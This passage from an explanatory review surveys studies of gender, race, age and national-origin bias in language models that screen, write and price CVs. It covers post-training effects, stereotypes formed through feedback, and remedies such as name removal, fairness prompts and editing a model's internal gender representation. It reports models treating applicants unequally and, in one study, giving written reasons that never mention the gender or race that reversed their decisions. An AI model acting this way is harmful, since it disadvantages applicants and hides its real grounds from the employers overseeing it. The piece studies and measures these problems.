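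OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so some of these differences may be between versions. Version changes can't explain all of them, because Geiger and colleagues point to two CV-screening studies that used the same June 2023 version, and one found extensive gender and racial bias while the other found none. The reversal between generations is real for the task Gao and colleagues used, but it would be wrong to say that models in general favoured men in 2023. Why newer models lean towards women is a separate question about their training.

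Model size explains little of the difference in bias between models. Rozado found no sign that larger models were less biased, and the six models in the Indian study are all about the same size but range from a strong preference for women to a strong preference for men. Llama 3.1 8B favoured men in the Indian study, where it chose women for only 41% of the advertisements, but favoured women by 0.84 points in the US audit. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the task, the jobs or the applicants' details.

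The effect of a forced choice is clearer, because Rozado used both methods with the same models and CVs. Forcing a choice made the preference for women much larger but didn't reverse it. A forced choice therefore can't explain why Qwen chose men in the Indian study, which also used one. The lack of CVs in that study might explain it, since a model given only the candidates' titles may rely more on who usually does the job. An auditor could test this by adding matched CVs to the same advertisements.

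The mix of occupations tested can change which gender a model appears to favour, as well as the size of the gap. In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) had GPT-4o score 2,350 invented Mexican CVs in each of six occupations, then switched the name and stated gender on each CV and had GPT-4o score it again. GPT-4o favoured men as truck drivers and software developers, and women as nurses and primary school teachers. These results match common stereotypes, but GPT-4o also favoured women as chief financial officers. Averaging over all six jobs would partly cancel these differences, and a study in PNAS has documented the same problem.

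Occupation had a weaker influence in Rozado's study. Models chose women more often in occupations that employ more women (a correlation of 0.48), but still favoured them in male-dominated occupations. The wording of job advertisements may also affect models' choices. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese CVs, cites work by Sivakaminathan and Musi in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT's judgements of candidates reflected the same emphasis.

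Studies disagree partly because they test different types of program. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested embedding models, which turn CVs and a job description into lists of numbers and rank the CVs by how similar their lists are to the job description's. These models favoured female-associated names 11% of the time and White-associated names 85% of the time, according to the University of Washington. Results for chatbots may not apply to employers that use embedding models to search a database of CVs.

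The existing data show that forced choices widen the gender gap and that occupation can reverse it. They also suggest that model size is an unlikely cause. They can't separate the effect of how recent a model is from the effect of the task, because nobody has run several 2023 models and several recent ones through the same scoring, pass-or-reject and paired tests.

### Is a preference for women a bias?

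Under statistical parity, a preference for women is as much a bias as a preference for men. By that standard, Claude 3 Haiku, with a gap of 5.80 points, was about three times as biased as GPT-3.5 Turbo, with a gap of 1.92. Gao and colleagues also treat a preference in either direction as unfair.

An and colleagues suggest that a model that favours women could reduce the gender bias in human hiring. Rozado describes the wider disagreement as one between individual fairness, which requires treating similar people the same, and group fairness, which can allow treating people differently to make outcomes more equal.

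A model's preference for women can offset a bias against them only where that bias exists. Kline, Rose and Walters found no significant overall gender gap in callbacks from large US employers, though some companies favoured men and others favoured women. A model that favoured women everywhere would counter the bias at companies that favour men but add to it at those that favour women. If its preference is stronger in occupations where women are already the majority, as in Rozado's study, it would also be largest where women need it least. An employer may have good reasons to favour an underrepresented group, but a model's unrequested preference for certain names is a poor way to do it.

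### Foreign-sounding names

Much less evidence exists on national origin. In the most detailed audit, Lippens paired each of 1,920 real Flemish vacancies with 18 versions of a suitable CV, making 34,560 combinations. The versions differed only in the name, which suggested a man or a woman from one of nine groups. GPT-3.5 rated how likely it would be to invite each applicant to an interview.

GPT-3.5 gave applicants with Dutch names an average score of 67.6 and scored every other group significantly lower. The gap was largest for Eastern European names (2.42 points), followed by Asian (2.16), Turkish (1.75), Central African (1.55), Arab (1.41) and White American names (0.96). Human recruiters tend to discriminate most against Arab applicants, so GPT-3.5's scores do not simply reproduce the human pattern.

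Every CV gave the applicant's nationality as Belgian, so these penalties are for perceived origin, not foreign citizenship. Language may explain some of them. The penalty for White American names suggests that GPT-3.5 favoured names that matched the Dutch prompt. The gap between Dutch and other names was also wider for jobs that required very good Dutch than for those that required good Dutch, even though all the CVs for a vacancy listed the same language skills. Lippens interprets this as statistical discrimination, in which the model uses a name as a clue to how well the applicant speaks Dutch.

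GPT-3.5 showed no overall gender gap, but it scored Turkish women about 1.2 points lower than Turkish men, according to the study's regression coefficients. Women also scored about two points lower than men for site manager jobs. Scores for individual names sometimes differed by more than the averages for whole groups. Among the Central African men, for instance, "Tanguy Mangala" averaged seven points more than "Gaetan Bihsinga". Lippens acknowledges that, with 812 names in the study, some large differences would arise by chance.

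A penalty of one or two points could lose someone an interview, depending on the cut-off score. GPT-3.5 gave a score of exactly 70 in 42% of cases and exactly 50 in another 25%. If the cut-off were 50, almost 97% of applicants would pass, so pass rates could differ little between groups. But an applicant whose name lowered their score from 70 to 50 would fail if the cut-off were 70.

It is unclear whether newer models behave the same way, although Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache found no significant name effect in the four they tested. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports that, in India, Rao and colleagues detected no significant effect from changing names associated with gender, caste and region in interview transcripts, while Zaveri and Shah found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often. The closest test that explicitly named a foreign country was Mao and Zhao's experiment on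 immigration decisions.

Removing names would not necessarily hide an applicant's origin. *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-learning-powered Automated Resume Screening* (2023) found that a program could partly recognise national origin from a person's writing, because people from the same country tend to share vocabulary and interests. The study concerned an older kind of screening based on word embeddings, but the same clues are available to modern models.

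## What happens when one model writes the CV and another judges it?

When models both write and judge CVs, an applicant's gender can affect the result twice. In *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS on 16 November 2026, six models wrote different CVs for women and men. Models also scored the same CV differently when only the stated gender changed. Women lost out in heavily male-dominated jobs and gained in heavily female-dominated ones, so the average gap was close to zero. The screening audits in the previous section could detect only the bias in scoring, because only the name or stated gender on their CVs depended on whether the applicant was a man or a woman.

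### From reference letters to invented careers

Researchers found an early version of the problem in reference letters. In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023), Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT and Alpaca write letters for women and men. The women's letters had more about personality, and the men's had more about leadership and ability. In some tests the model worked from a biography, and there were signs that details it invented added to the bias. Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, also reported experimental evidence of gender bias in ChatGPT's letters. A warm letter isn't necessarily weak, though, and a difference in vocabulary doesn't show that a reader would choose someone else.

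Fewer years of experience on a CV are a more obvious disadvantage. For a 2025 Nature paper, *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write more than 34,500 CVs for 54 occupations, using typical male or female names (Stanford University, 2025). ChatGPT gave the women work histories that made them look younger and less experienced than the men. According to the paper, women and men in the US workforce do not differ systematically in age, so ChatGPT was not simply reproducing a real age difference.

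The team then had ChatGPT rate CVs, and it gave older men higher ratings. This may partly be because ChatGPT had written longer careers for the men and employers often value experience, so the result isn't clear evidence of bias in the rating itself. Women would be worse off either way, but making the scoring even-handed would not remove a disadvantage that came from the CVs.

### What the six models wrote

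The researchers designed the PNAS experiment to separate these causes. They chose 98 occupations in the US labour market and had models write 35,280 CVs, 60 per model for each occupation. They assigned the applicant's gender at random and kept the other conditions the same. *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (Antipov, 2026), a detailed Russian press account, lists the models as OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, xAI's Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

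The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties. These qualities are pleasant but rarely lead to promotion. Ullasci and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-5's adjectives for Italian graduates, but the descriptions here appeared in a document an applicant might send.

The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, and trained a separate program to tell from the remaining text whether the model had been writing for a woman or a man. The program was right 81% of the time, whereas guessing would be right half the time with equal numbers of women and men.

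An accuracy of 81% may suggest that the two sets of CVs looked very different, but a program can combine many faint signals. Suppose the CVs differ on k independent traits, such as how often they mention helping colleagues. Suppose also that each trait follows a bell curve, and that the averages for women and men are d standard deviations apart. The best possible program is then right with probability

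accuracy = Φ(d√k / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre. If the program had only one trait to go on, d would have to be about 1.76 for it to reach 81%, which is an enormous difference. With 50 traits, a d of about 0.25 is enough. Few readers would notice a difference that small in any one trait.

The result shows that deleting the name from a model-written CV doesn't hide gender, at least from a program trained to detect it. As Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) notes, the figure doesn't measure how accurately an employer could identify a real applicant's gender.

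CVs that people write themselves can also contain such clues. *Gender differences in resume language and gender gaps in salary expectations* cites evidence that employers may infer gender from other signals when a CV is anonymous. It also cites a finding that women who used less feminine language in cover letters were less likely to be hired for male-dominated jobs. Advising women to make a model-written CV sound more masculine could therefore hurt their chances, because a human reader may penalise the change.

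### Separating the wording from the label

If women's CVs receive lower scores than men's, the judge may be responding to the text of the CVs or to the applicant's stated gender. The researchers could separate the two by changing only the gender label on a finished CV, since any change in the score must then come from the label. To isolate the effect of the text, they could keep the label the same and compare CVs that models had written for women with those written for men.

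The table shows how this works with invented scores out of 100.

| | Labelled as a man's | Labelled as a woman's |
|---|---|---|
| **Written for a man** | 75.0 | 73.8 |
| **Written for a woman** | 74.2 | 73.0 |

A man with a CV written for a man scores 75.0, and a woman with a CV written for a woman scores 73.0, a gap of 2 points, or 2.7%. Changing only the label (across a row) accounts for 1.2 points of this, and changing only the wording (down a column) accounts for the other 0.8. An audit that only swapped names on a fixed CV would miss the effect of the wording.

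The two effects add up to the total gap here because labelling the candidate a woman lowers the score by the same amount on either CV. The label's effect could instead depend on the wording. For example, a judge might ignore a line about helping colleagues in a man's CV but treat it as a sign of a junior role in a woman's. If the bottom-right score were 72.5 instead of 73.0, the total gap would be 2.5 points, and half a point of that would come from the combination of wording and label.

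Calling the difference between the rows "wording" is also slightly misleading. A model given only an occupation and a gender has to invent the applicant's career, so it may give men better achievements as well as more assertive adjectives. A judge that rewards better achievements is working as intended, even though the writing model invented the difference.

Economists similarly distinguish direct discrimination, in which a decision-maker treats identical applicants differently, from systemic discrimination, which includes disadvantages that earlier decisions have built into an application. Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) used this distinction in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, which appears to be an earlier version of the PNAS study. They reported that models discriminated against women, and that the bias grew when models both produced and screened the applications.

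The 2024 results indicated an overall bias against women, but the average scoring gap in the 2026 paper was near zero. Newer models may explain the difference, since all six in the 2026 paper came out after the 2024 results. This would fit the shift towards women that Gao and colleagues found between GPT-3.5 and newer models. Changes in the occupations or prompts could also have affected the average.

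The original plan, registered under the same title (Elass, 2024), had three versions of each task. The model is told that the job seeker is a woman, told that the job seeker is a man, or not told the gender. The version without a gender can show whether a model marks women down or men up. The gap between women and men alone cannot show this, because it would be the same in both cases.

### How opposite gaps cancel

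In occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, female applicants scored about 2.7% lower than male ones. Antipov reports that women had an advantage of about the same size in occupations where they hold more than 80% of the jobs. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the paper, describes the same pattern for men, who are at a disadvantage in occupations where they are the minority.

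The researchers also simulated an initial screening, in which women passed 4.8 percentage points less often than men in the most male-dominated occupations. To see how an average can hide this, suppose a model screens 1,000 men's and 1,000 women's CVs for each of two jobs, and the bias is equally large in both.

| Job | Men who pass | Women who pass | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roofer | 500 of 1,000 | 452 of 1,000 | 4.8 for men |
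| Dental hygienist | 452 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 | 4.8 for women |
| Both jobs | 952 of 2,000 | 952 of 2,000 | 0 |

The model puts women who want to be roofers and men who want to be dental hygienists at a disadvantage. An auditor who looks only at the bottom row would miss this and conclude that the model is fair, because 47.6% of both men and women pass overall.

Real applicants would not be evenly split between men and women. If 950 men and 50 women applied to be roofers, with the same pass rates, women would make up 5% of the applicants and about 4.5% of those who passed. Only two or three women would lose a place because of the bias, but they are the people who could make the occupation less male. The bias would likewise work against men applying to be dental hygienists.

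If about half of all applicants pass and the scores follow a bell curve, a small shift of 0.12 standard deviations is enough to produce a gap of 4.8 points. As in the single-stage audits, the gap matters more when few people pass. With a gap of this size, the impact ratio falls below the 80% warning level when fewer than 24% of men pass, and many employers with a popular vacancy are more selective than that.

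Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, commenting for SMC España, recommends auditing models occupation by occupation. This is sensible but takes a lot of data. An auditor would need roughly 1,700 separate CVs for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4.8-point gap in a single job where about half of applicants pass. Using each CV under both labels would reduce that number but would not measure the effect of the wording. An auditor who tested 98 occupations separately at the usual 5% threshold should also expect about five false alarms if the model were fair. Grouping occupations by women's share of the workforce greatly reduces these problems, though it can hide an unusual job within a group.

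Carrasco Farré also thinks the cancelling explains why earlier studies contradicted one another, and it probably does explain some of the disagreement. Cruz and colleagues found a similar dependence on occupation when GPT-4o scored Mexican CVs, and an audit of mostly female-dominated jobs could easily find a small overall advantage for women.

Rozado's results are harder to reconcile with this explanation, because the models Rozado tested chose women more often even in male-dominated occupations. The PNAS researchers used scores instead of a forced choice, but that probably doesn't fully explain the difference, since the models in Rozado's study did not favour men when they scored CVs separately either. Considering the CVs' wording as well doesn't settle the question, because the PNAS researchers found an effect from the label alone. Running the PNAS study's CVs through Rozado's paired test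 would show whether the difference comes from the judging task or the CVs.

### Lower suggested pay, and a reversal

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models suggested 1.6% less pay for women than for men on average. On a monthly salary of $5,000, that is about $79 a month, or roughly $950 a year. In occupations where the real pay gap between women and men is especially large, the difference could reach about $186 a month, or roughly $2,200 a year, according to Antipov.

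Carrasco Farré notes that the average difference is far smaller than the real pay gap. The difference is close to the 1% that Geiger and colleagues found in 2024 when they asked ChatGPT what salary a graduate should request. A model can therefore give women and men almost equal average suitability scores and still suggest lower pay for the women, which an audit of the scores alone would miss.

The researchers also indicated gender with a first name instead of stating it. Five of the six models still suggested lower pay for women in occupations with large pay gaps, while GPT 5.4 suggested higher pay for women. In the negotiation study by Born and colleagues, which also used names, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini recommended higher salaries to men. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and tasks, but they are a reason not to predict one model's behaviour from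 that of a closely related model.

The reversal also limits what employers can infer from the 1.6% figure about real applications, which usually indicate gender only through a name. The test with names is a better guide to how GPT 5.4 would treat their applicants.

### Do models prefer CVs from other models?

Using one model to write CVs and another to judge them may add a bias unrelated to gender. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave models pairs of comparable items, one described by a model and the other by a person. The models chose the model-described item more often than human judges did. Slotnisky (2026), in *El nuevo sesgo de la IA*, reports on a hiring study in which AI screening tools tended to choose CVs that applicants had produced with the same tool.

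This preference probably doesn't explain the gender gaps in the PNAS study. Models wrote all the CVs, and the researchers assigned gender at random, so a judge that favored a particular model's prose should have raised the scores of women and men alike. The preference could matter more in real hiring. If men used these tools more often than women, or were more likely to use the same one as the employer, they would gain an advantage even from a judge that ignored gender. Testing this would require data on which tools applicants use.

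### What reduced the differences

The researchers tested three ways of reducing the bias. Asking the models to be gender-neutral made little difference. One likely reason is that the bias, like the one in the workshop test, appears only across many cases, and a model that handles one CV at a time cannot compare them. Carrasco Farré considers the weak effect of these instructions important because, in his experience, many companies rely on them.

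Asking the models to favour women raised women's scores far too much. The increase was more than 20%, over seven times the 2.7% gap in the most male-dominated jobs. A woman who would have scored 73 would get about 88. The models raised women's scores regardless of occupation, even where women already had the advantage. An employer could try a milder instruction, but would have to measure its effect in each occupation, and a new version of the model might respond differently.

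Giving the models fuller details of the applicant's education and experience worked better, but only when they were writing CVs, not judging them. The CVs for women and men became more alike, presumably because the models had less to invent. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that the details models made up in reference letters added to the bias. It is also encouraging for real applicants, who can supply details of their careers and check the draft against them. A request for "a CV for a female electrician" leaves much more room for stereotypes than one that includes dates, qualifications and finished projects.

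The bias in scoring remained even with the fuller details. Wang and colleagues similarly found that longer CVs made no significant difference to the gender gap in most models. An applicant can therefore do something about bias in the writing of the CV, but very little about bias in the scoring. The employer could remove the direct effect of the gender label by hiding it before the model scores the CV, but any differences in wording would remain in the text being scored.

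## Where does the bias come from, and what reduces it?

Base models pick up stereotypes about who does which job from the text they learn from. Post-training reduces the influence of these stereotypes, but in hiring it also produces a general preference for women. Models can also form new stereotypes while they work if they see the results of their earlier choices. Hiding names fails when other details reveal gender, and instructions to be fair are unreliable and sometimes backfire. Editing a model's internal representation of gender has worked best in tests, but it requires access to the model's internals.

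### Patterns in the training text

A base model has had no post-training, so a gap between groups in its answers must come from its training text or from the wording of the test. LLaMA 65B, for example, is a base model, and in the audit that asked for job suggestions for a laid-off friend, it suggested assistant jobs more often for women and mechanical trades more often for men.

Wang, Shen and Thaler provide the most detailed evidence on hiring in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026). They tested 29 models, including nine base models, on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 fictitious candidates from public labour-market data and made eight versions of each CV, each stating a different combination of gender, race and disability near the top. Each model then chose between two candidates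 70,800 times.

The two candidates had different qualifications, so the team used a regression to separate the effect of gender from everything else:

ln(odds of choosing A over B) = β × (difference in gender) + the effects of race, disability, qualifications and order

The difference in gender is 1 if only A is a woman, −1 if only B is, and 0 if they have the same gender. If the candidates are otherwise identical, the model picks a woman over a man with probability 1/(1 + e^−β), which is 50% when β is zero.

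For the base models, β was 0.0255, so they would pick the woman about 50.6% of the time. This slight preference was absent in the occupations with the fewest women and largest in those with the most, as one would expect if the models had learned from text that describes the existing workforce.

These figures may understate what the base models had learned. Qualifications hardly affected their choices either, so the models were choosing almost at random, and those choices are weak evidence of what associations they had learned. The results also don't show which training texts caused the bias. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model again on altered text, for example with the workers' genders swapped.

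### What post-training changes

To isolate the effect of post-training, Wang, Shen and Thaler compared ten base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training raised a woman's chance of beating an otherwise identical man from 50.6% to 53.2%. All 20 post-trained models in the study favoured women, by 13% on average, about as much as an extra year of education would have helped. Human employers also favour women, but only by about 4%, according to the review of 169 correspondence experiments that the team used for comparison.

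The paper's headline figure is that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, or roughly fivefold. This overstates the change in gender's weight relative to qualifications, because post-training also made the models three to five times as responsive to every qualification. Being a woman was worth about 1.2 years of education in the base models and about 1.3 in the post-trained models. Relative to grades or technology skills, the weight on gender rose by 40% to 50%.

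But the results for different occupations show that greater responsiveness doesn't explain everything. The table gives the chance that a model picks a woman over an otherwise identical man, calculated from the study's regression for occupations of average pay and size.

| | Occupation with the fewest women | Occupation with the most women |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 49.9% | 51.3% |
| Post-trained models | 52.7% | 53.6% |

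Post-training added a general preference for women and reduced the weight of the workforce stereotype relative to everything else. Women gained an advantage in both columns, while the difference between the columns stayed small. If post-training had simply magnified the base models' leanings about fourfold, women would still have no advantage in the most male-dominated occupation, and the two columns would differ by more than five points. The added preference for women was also stronger in better-paid occupations, which was not clearly true of the base models.

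Both changes could result from post-training that rewards answers treating women as equally capable. When a user asks for job ideas, a model trained this way can give men and women the same list, and Llama3-Instruct did appear to suggest a more even mix of jobs than its base model. When a model has to pick one of two similar candidates, it has no neutral answer, and the same training may lead it to favour the woman. The training may have little effect on negotiation advice, because a suggestion about parental leave doesn't look like prejudice. This explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require running all three tasks on the same models before and after post-training.

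Wang and colleagues also analysed the models' choices to look for the mechanism behind the bias. Post-trained models gave women more credit than men for the same general skills and work experience. When a CV listed no work experience, and so gave no evidence of those skills, women's advantage shrank by about 30%. The team sees a parallel with statistical discrimination by human employers and describes the reduction as a penalty, but women without work experience still did better than otherwise identical men.

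The team then examined the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose training data is fully public. Of 110,295 examples about safety, 5.8% mentioned gender. Disability came up less often, especially in examples that argued for equal treatment. This difference may help explain why post-trained models on average favored women more but marked disabled candidates down. But the comparison covers only gender, disability and race, and the team didn't retrain the model on different examples to see whether its preferences changed.

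Finally, they changed a candidate's stated gender from male to female and measured how far this shifted Olmo 3's internal state towards choosing that candidate. Post-training made the shift larger, mostly in the later steps of the model's computation. This shows where the preference is in the model, but not why the training created it.

### Do different models reject the same people?

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found a smaller effect on gender bias. The study tested the base and post-trained versions of ten open models, each from a different provider. The models chose between two short profiles for jobs in 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. Names signalled gender and race, and graduation years signalled age. Each model made every comparison 20 times, half of them with the order reversed.

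Post-training moved the gap between women and men by 1.1 percentage points in women's favour. Without one outlier, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, the shift was 0.5 points. On the same scale, the shift in the 177-occupation study was about 2.5 points for evenly matched candidates, so the two results are closer than they appear from the 396% figure. The remaining difference may be due to the choice of models, or to how gender was indicated, since one study stated it and the other implied it through names.

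Post-training had a larger and more consistent effect on age. It reduced callbacks for older applicants by 3.6 points on average, and they fell in eight of the ten models. Intermediate versions of Olmo 3 suggest that this happened mainly during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example responses. That stage also did the most to improve how well the model chose candidates by their qualifications, so a developer can't simply skip it.

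Bone and colleagues mainly examined whether models agree about whom to reject. They counted an applicant as "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants in this way, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. If each model had independently favoured one of the two candidates at random, the figure would have been about 1%.

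Most of the increase came from the post-trained models agreeing more about qualifications, and an applicant whom every model rejects may just be the weaker candidate. However, the post-trained models' exclusion rates ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups, mainly because of age. Human employers differ a good deal in whom they favour, so someone unfairly rejected by one company can try another, but this helps less if the next company's model makes the same choice.

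The two studies make it likely that post-training increases the preference for women in hiring, by a small amount in most models. They don't explain why GPT-3.5 favoured men in one audit while later models favoured women, because GPT-3.5 had also been through post-training. If post-training caused that change, its content must have changed. Post-training is also probably not the only source of bias. Bone and colleagues cite work by Itzhak and colleagues that traced models' cognitive biases mainly to the first stage of training, with a smaller effect from later instruction.

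### Feedback during a task

Models can also develop biases that were in neither their training text nor their post-training. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, demonstrated this with a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. The model advises the mayor of an invented city, whose residents belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it is given a vacancy, picks one of four applicants (one from each group), and is told whether the hire succeeded. Each success earns a point. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

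The jobs fall into four types, represented by doctors, lawyers, childcare aides and janitors. To measure how strongly a player sorts groups into types of job, the team used entropy, which is highest when a group's hires are spread evenly over the four types:

stratification = 2 − average of (−Σ p log₂ p)

Here p is the share of a group's hires in one type of job, the sum is over the four types, and the average is over groups. The score is 0 if every group's hires are spread evenly across the four types, 1 if they are split equally between two types, and 2 if they are all in one type.

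| Who chose the applicants | Stratification |
|---|---|
| Fair random choice | 0.25 |
| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 1.83 |

Even random choice scores above zero, because about ten hires per group rarely divide evenly. With that baseline subtracted, the leading models sorted the groups almost twice as strongly as people did. Newer and larger models sorted them more strongly than their predecessors did. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku.

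Yildirim (2026) reports in *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* that the study covered 15 models by July 2026. The newest were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, according to Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem*.

The stereotypes start with luck in the first hires. If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, the model hires more Tufa doctors and learns little about how the other groups would have done. If the first one fails, it may stop considering the Tufa for medicine. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) had already studied this process in people in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*. Wu and colleagues think stronger models are more prone to it because they draw sharper conclusions from past results.

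A model loses no points on average by repeating a successful choice. Any strategy earns an average of 36 points, so a model that hires only Tufa doctors does as well as one that tries everybody. When the team cut the success rate to 10%, most models spread their choices more widely, presumably because repeated failure led them to try someone else.

Existing associations with the groups' names probably don't explain the results, because a group that got the best jobs in one run often got different ones in the next. Claude Sonnet 4 was more consistent between runs when it answered without reasoning, so a preference for particular names or positions may have raised its score.

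Feedback can't explain the gender gaps in most of the audits described so far, because those audits sent each request separately and never told the model how a hire turned out. Feedback is a risk mainly in hiring systems that remember past results. The game is also weak evidence of how feedback would affect men and women, because a model would start with stereotypes about them, which experience could strengthen or correct.

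Asking the models to be fair reduced the sorting only in some cases. The most effective change was a bonus for variety, which added one point for the first hire from a group in a type of job, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. Almost every model then spread the groups more evenly than random choice would, although Gemini still sorted them. The bonus doesn't reduce the number of successful hires when all the groups are equally able, but it could if they differed in a relevant qualification, such as education.

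In a similar game about where to resettle refugees, giving the models more information about the candidates also reduced bias. Adding age and education lowered the stratification score by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. Wu and colleagues also raised the temperature to 1.5, which made a significant difference in only one of the four models they tested.

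### Removing names

The simplest remedy for a trained model is to hide the applicant's name. This works if the name is the only cue. When Rozado replaced names with neutral labels, the preference for women disappeared. Hiding names should not reduce accuracy much, because a name doesn't show how well someone would do the job, but Rozado did not measure this.

The weakness of this method is that other details can still reveal gender, as they did in the PNAS study's model-written CVs. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) showed that such clues can change decisions. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may differ in other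 ways, but the gap shrank when the researchers removed information about race from inside the models, so race was probably the main reason.

A women's college or maternity leave on a CV could reveal gender in the same way. An employer could delete these details too, but would eventually remove education and experience that matter for the job.

### Instructions in the prompt

An employer can also tell the model to be fair. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested this on seven models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4 and three sizes of LLaMA 2. The study used 120 real CVs from 24 industries and indicated gender with either a typically male or female first name or a neutral name followed by gendered pronouns. The models rated each applicant's qualifications, decided whether to hire them and suggested their pay.

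With the ordinary prompt, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. Most of the models still recommended lower pay for women, although the gap was under 3 cents on the dollar across all industries combined. The team then tried two remedies, separately and together: asking the model to give its reasons, and telling it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly.

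Neither remedy worked reliably, and the fairness instruction often made the hiring gap worse. The difference in hiring between typical male and female names was statistically significant in two of six models under the ordinary prompt and in five under the fairness instruction. For GPT-3.5, the p-value fell from about 0.01 to less than 10⁻²⁰. A lower p-value doesn't always mean a larger gap, but the number of CVs was the same both times, so the gap very probably grew. The team's bias score is 1 minus the p-value, so it rose only from 0.99 to 1.

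The wording may be part of the problem, since a model could take "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a request to favour women, which would add to its existing preference. More neutral wording may not help either, because asking for gender neutrality made little difference in the PNAS study.

Asking the models for reasons made them stricter with everyone, reducing hiring by 15% with typical names and 26% with pronouns. When the prompt already contained the fairness instruction, the reductions were 40% and 34%. Gerszberg and colleagues had no data on which candidates would have done the job well, so nobody can tell whether the stricter decisions were more accurate.

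Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions can work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. They wrote four instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of principles, and averaged the results. When the model received only a simple prompt and a CV, the gaps between groups were close to zero. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from the careers pages of Meta or General Motors. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

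Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, even with the anti-bias instructions still in the prompt. The gaps always favoured women over men and Black over White applicants, and were generally smaller for gender than for race. Meta's description contains phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, but the gaps remained about the same size when the team deleted those phrases. The tests mostly left out detailed job descriptions, so they were still simpler than real screening.

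Reading the model's reasoning doesn't reveal the bias. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 offered interviews to women and Black applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often than to men and white applicants. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 CVs where changing the applicant's gender or race reversed the decision, and the written reasoning never mentioned either. Sending the same CV twice under different names would expose the difference.

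### Editing the model's representation of gender

Instead of telling a model to ignore gender, a developer can try to remove gender from the information the model uses to decide. As a model processes text, it represents each word or fragment as a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers that corresponds to gender by averaging the lists for text about women, averaging those for text about men, and taking the difference. Karvonen and Marks then moved every list to the midpoint between the two averages along that direction:

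v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

v is the original list, u is the gender direction (scaled to length 1), v·u is the list's position along it, and b is the midpoint. Suppose text about women averages 3 on this scale and text about men averages −1, so the midpoint is 1. If a word in a woman's CV is at 2.6 and the same word in a man's CV is at −0.5, the edit moves both to 1. It leaves the rest of the information in the list unchanged.

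The researchers used short model-written scenarios to find the directions for gender and race, then applied the edit to four open models as they screened real CVs. The gaps typically fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5 points, even in the realistic tests where instructions had failed. The edit also reduced the gap between applicants from different colleges, although the directions came from more direct cues.

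To measure the cost, they gave the models MMLU, the general knowledge test that Sorokovikova and colleagues also used.

| Model | Points lost | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.7 | 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1 | 76.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 75.2% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.1 | 79.8% |

The edit reduced general knowledge negligibly in two models but noticeably in Gemma 3 12B. A cruder version, which set the gender and race components to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. General knowledge is an indirect measure of how well a model judges applicants. In tests where the models already showed little bias before the edit, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points, but that doesn't show whether the models accepted the right people.

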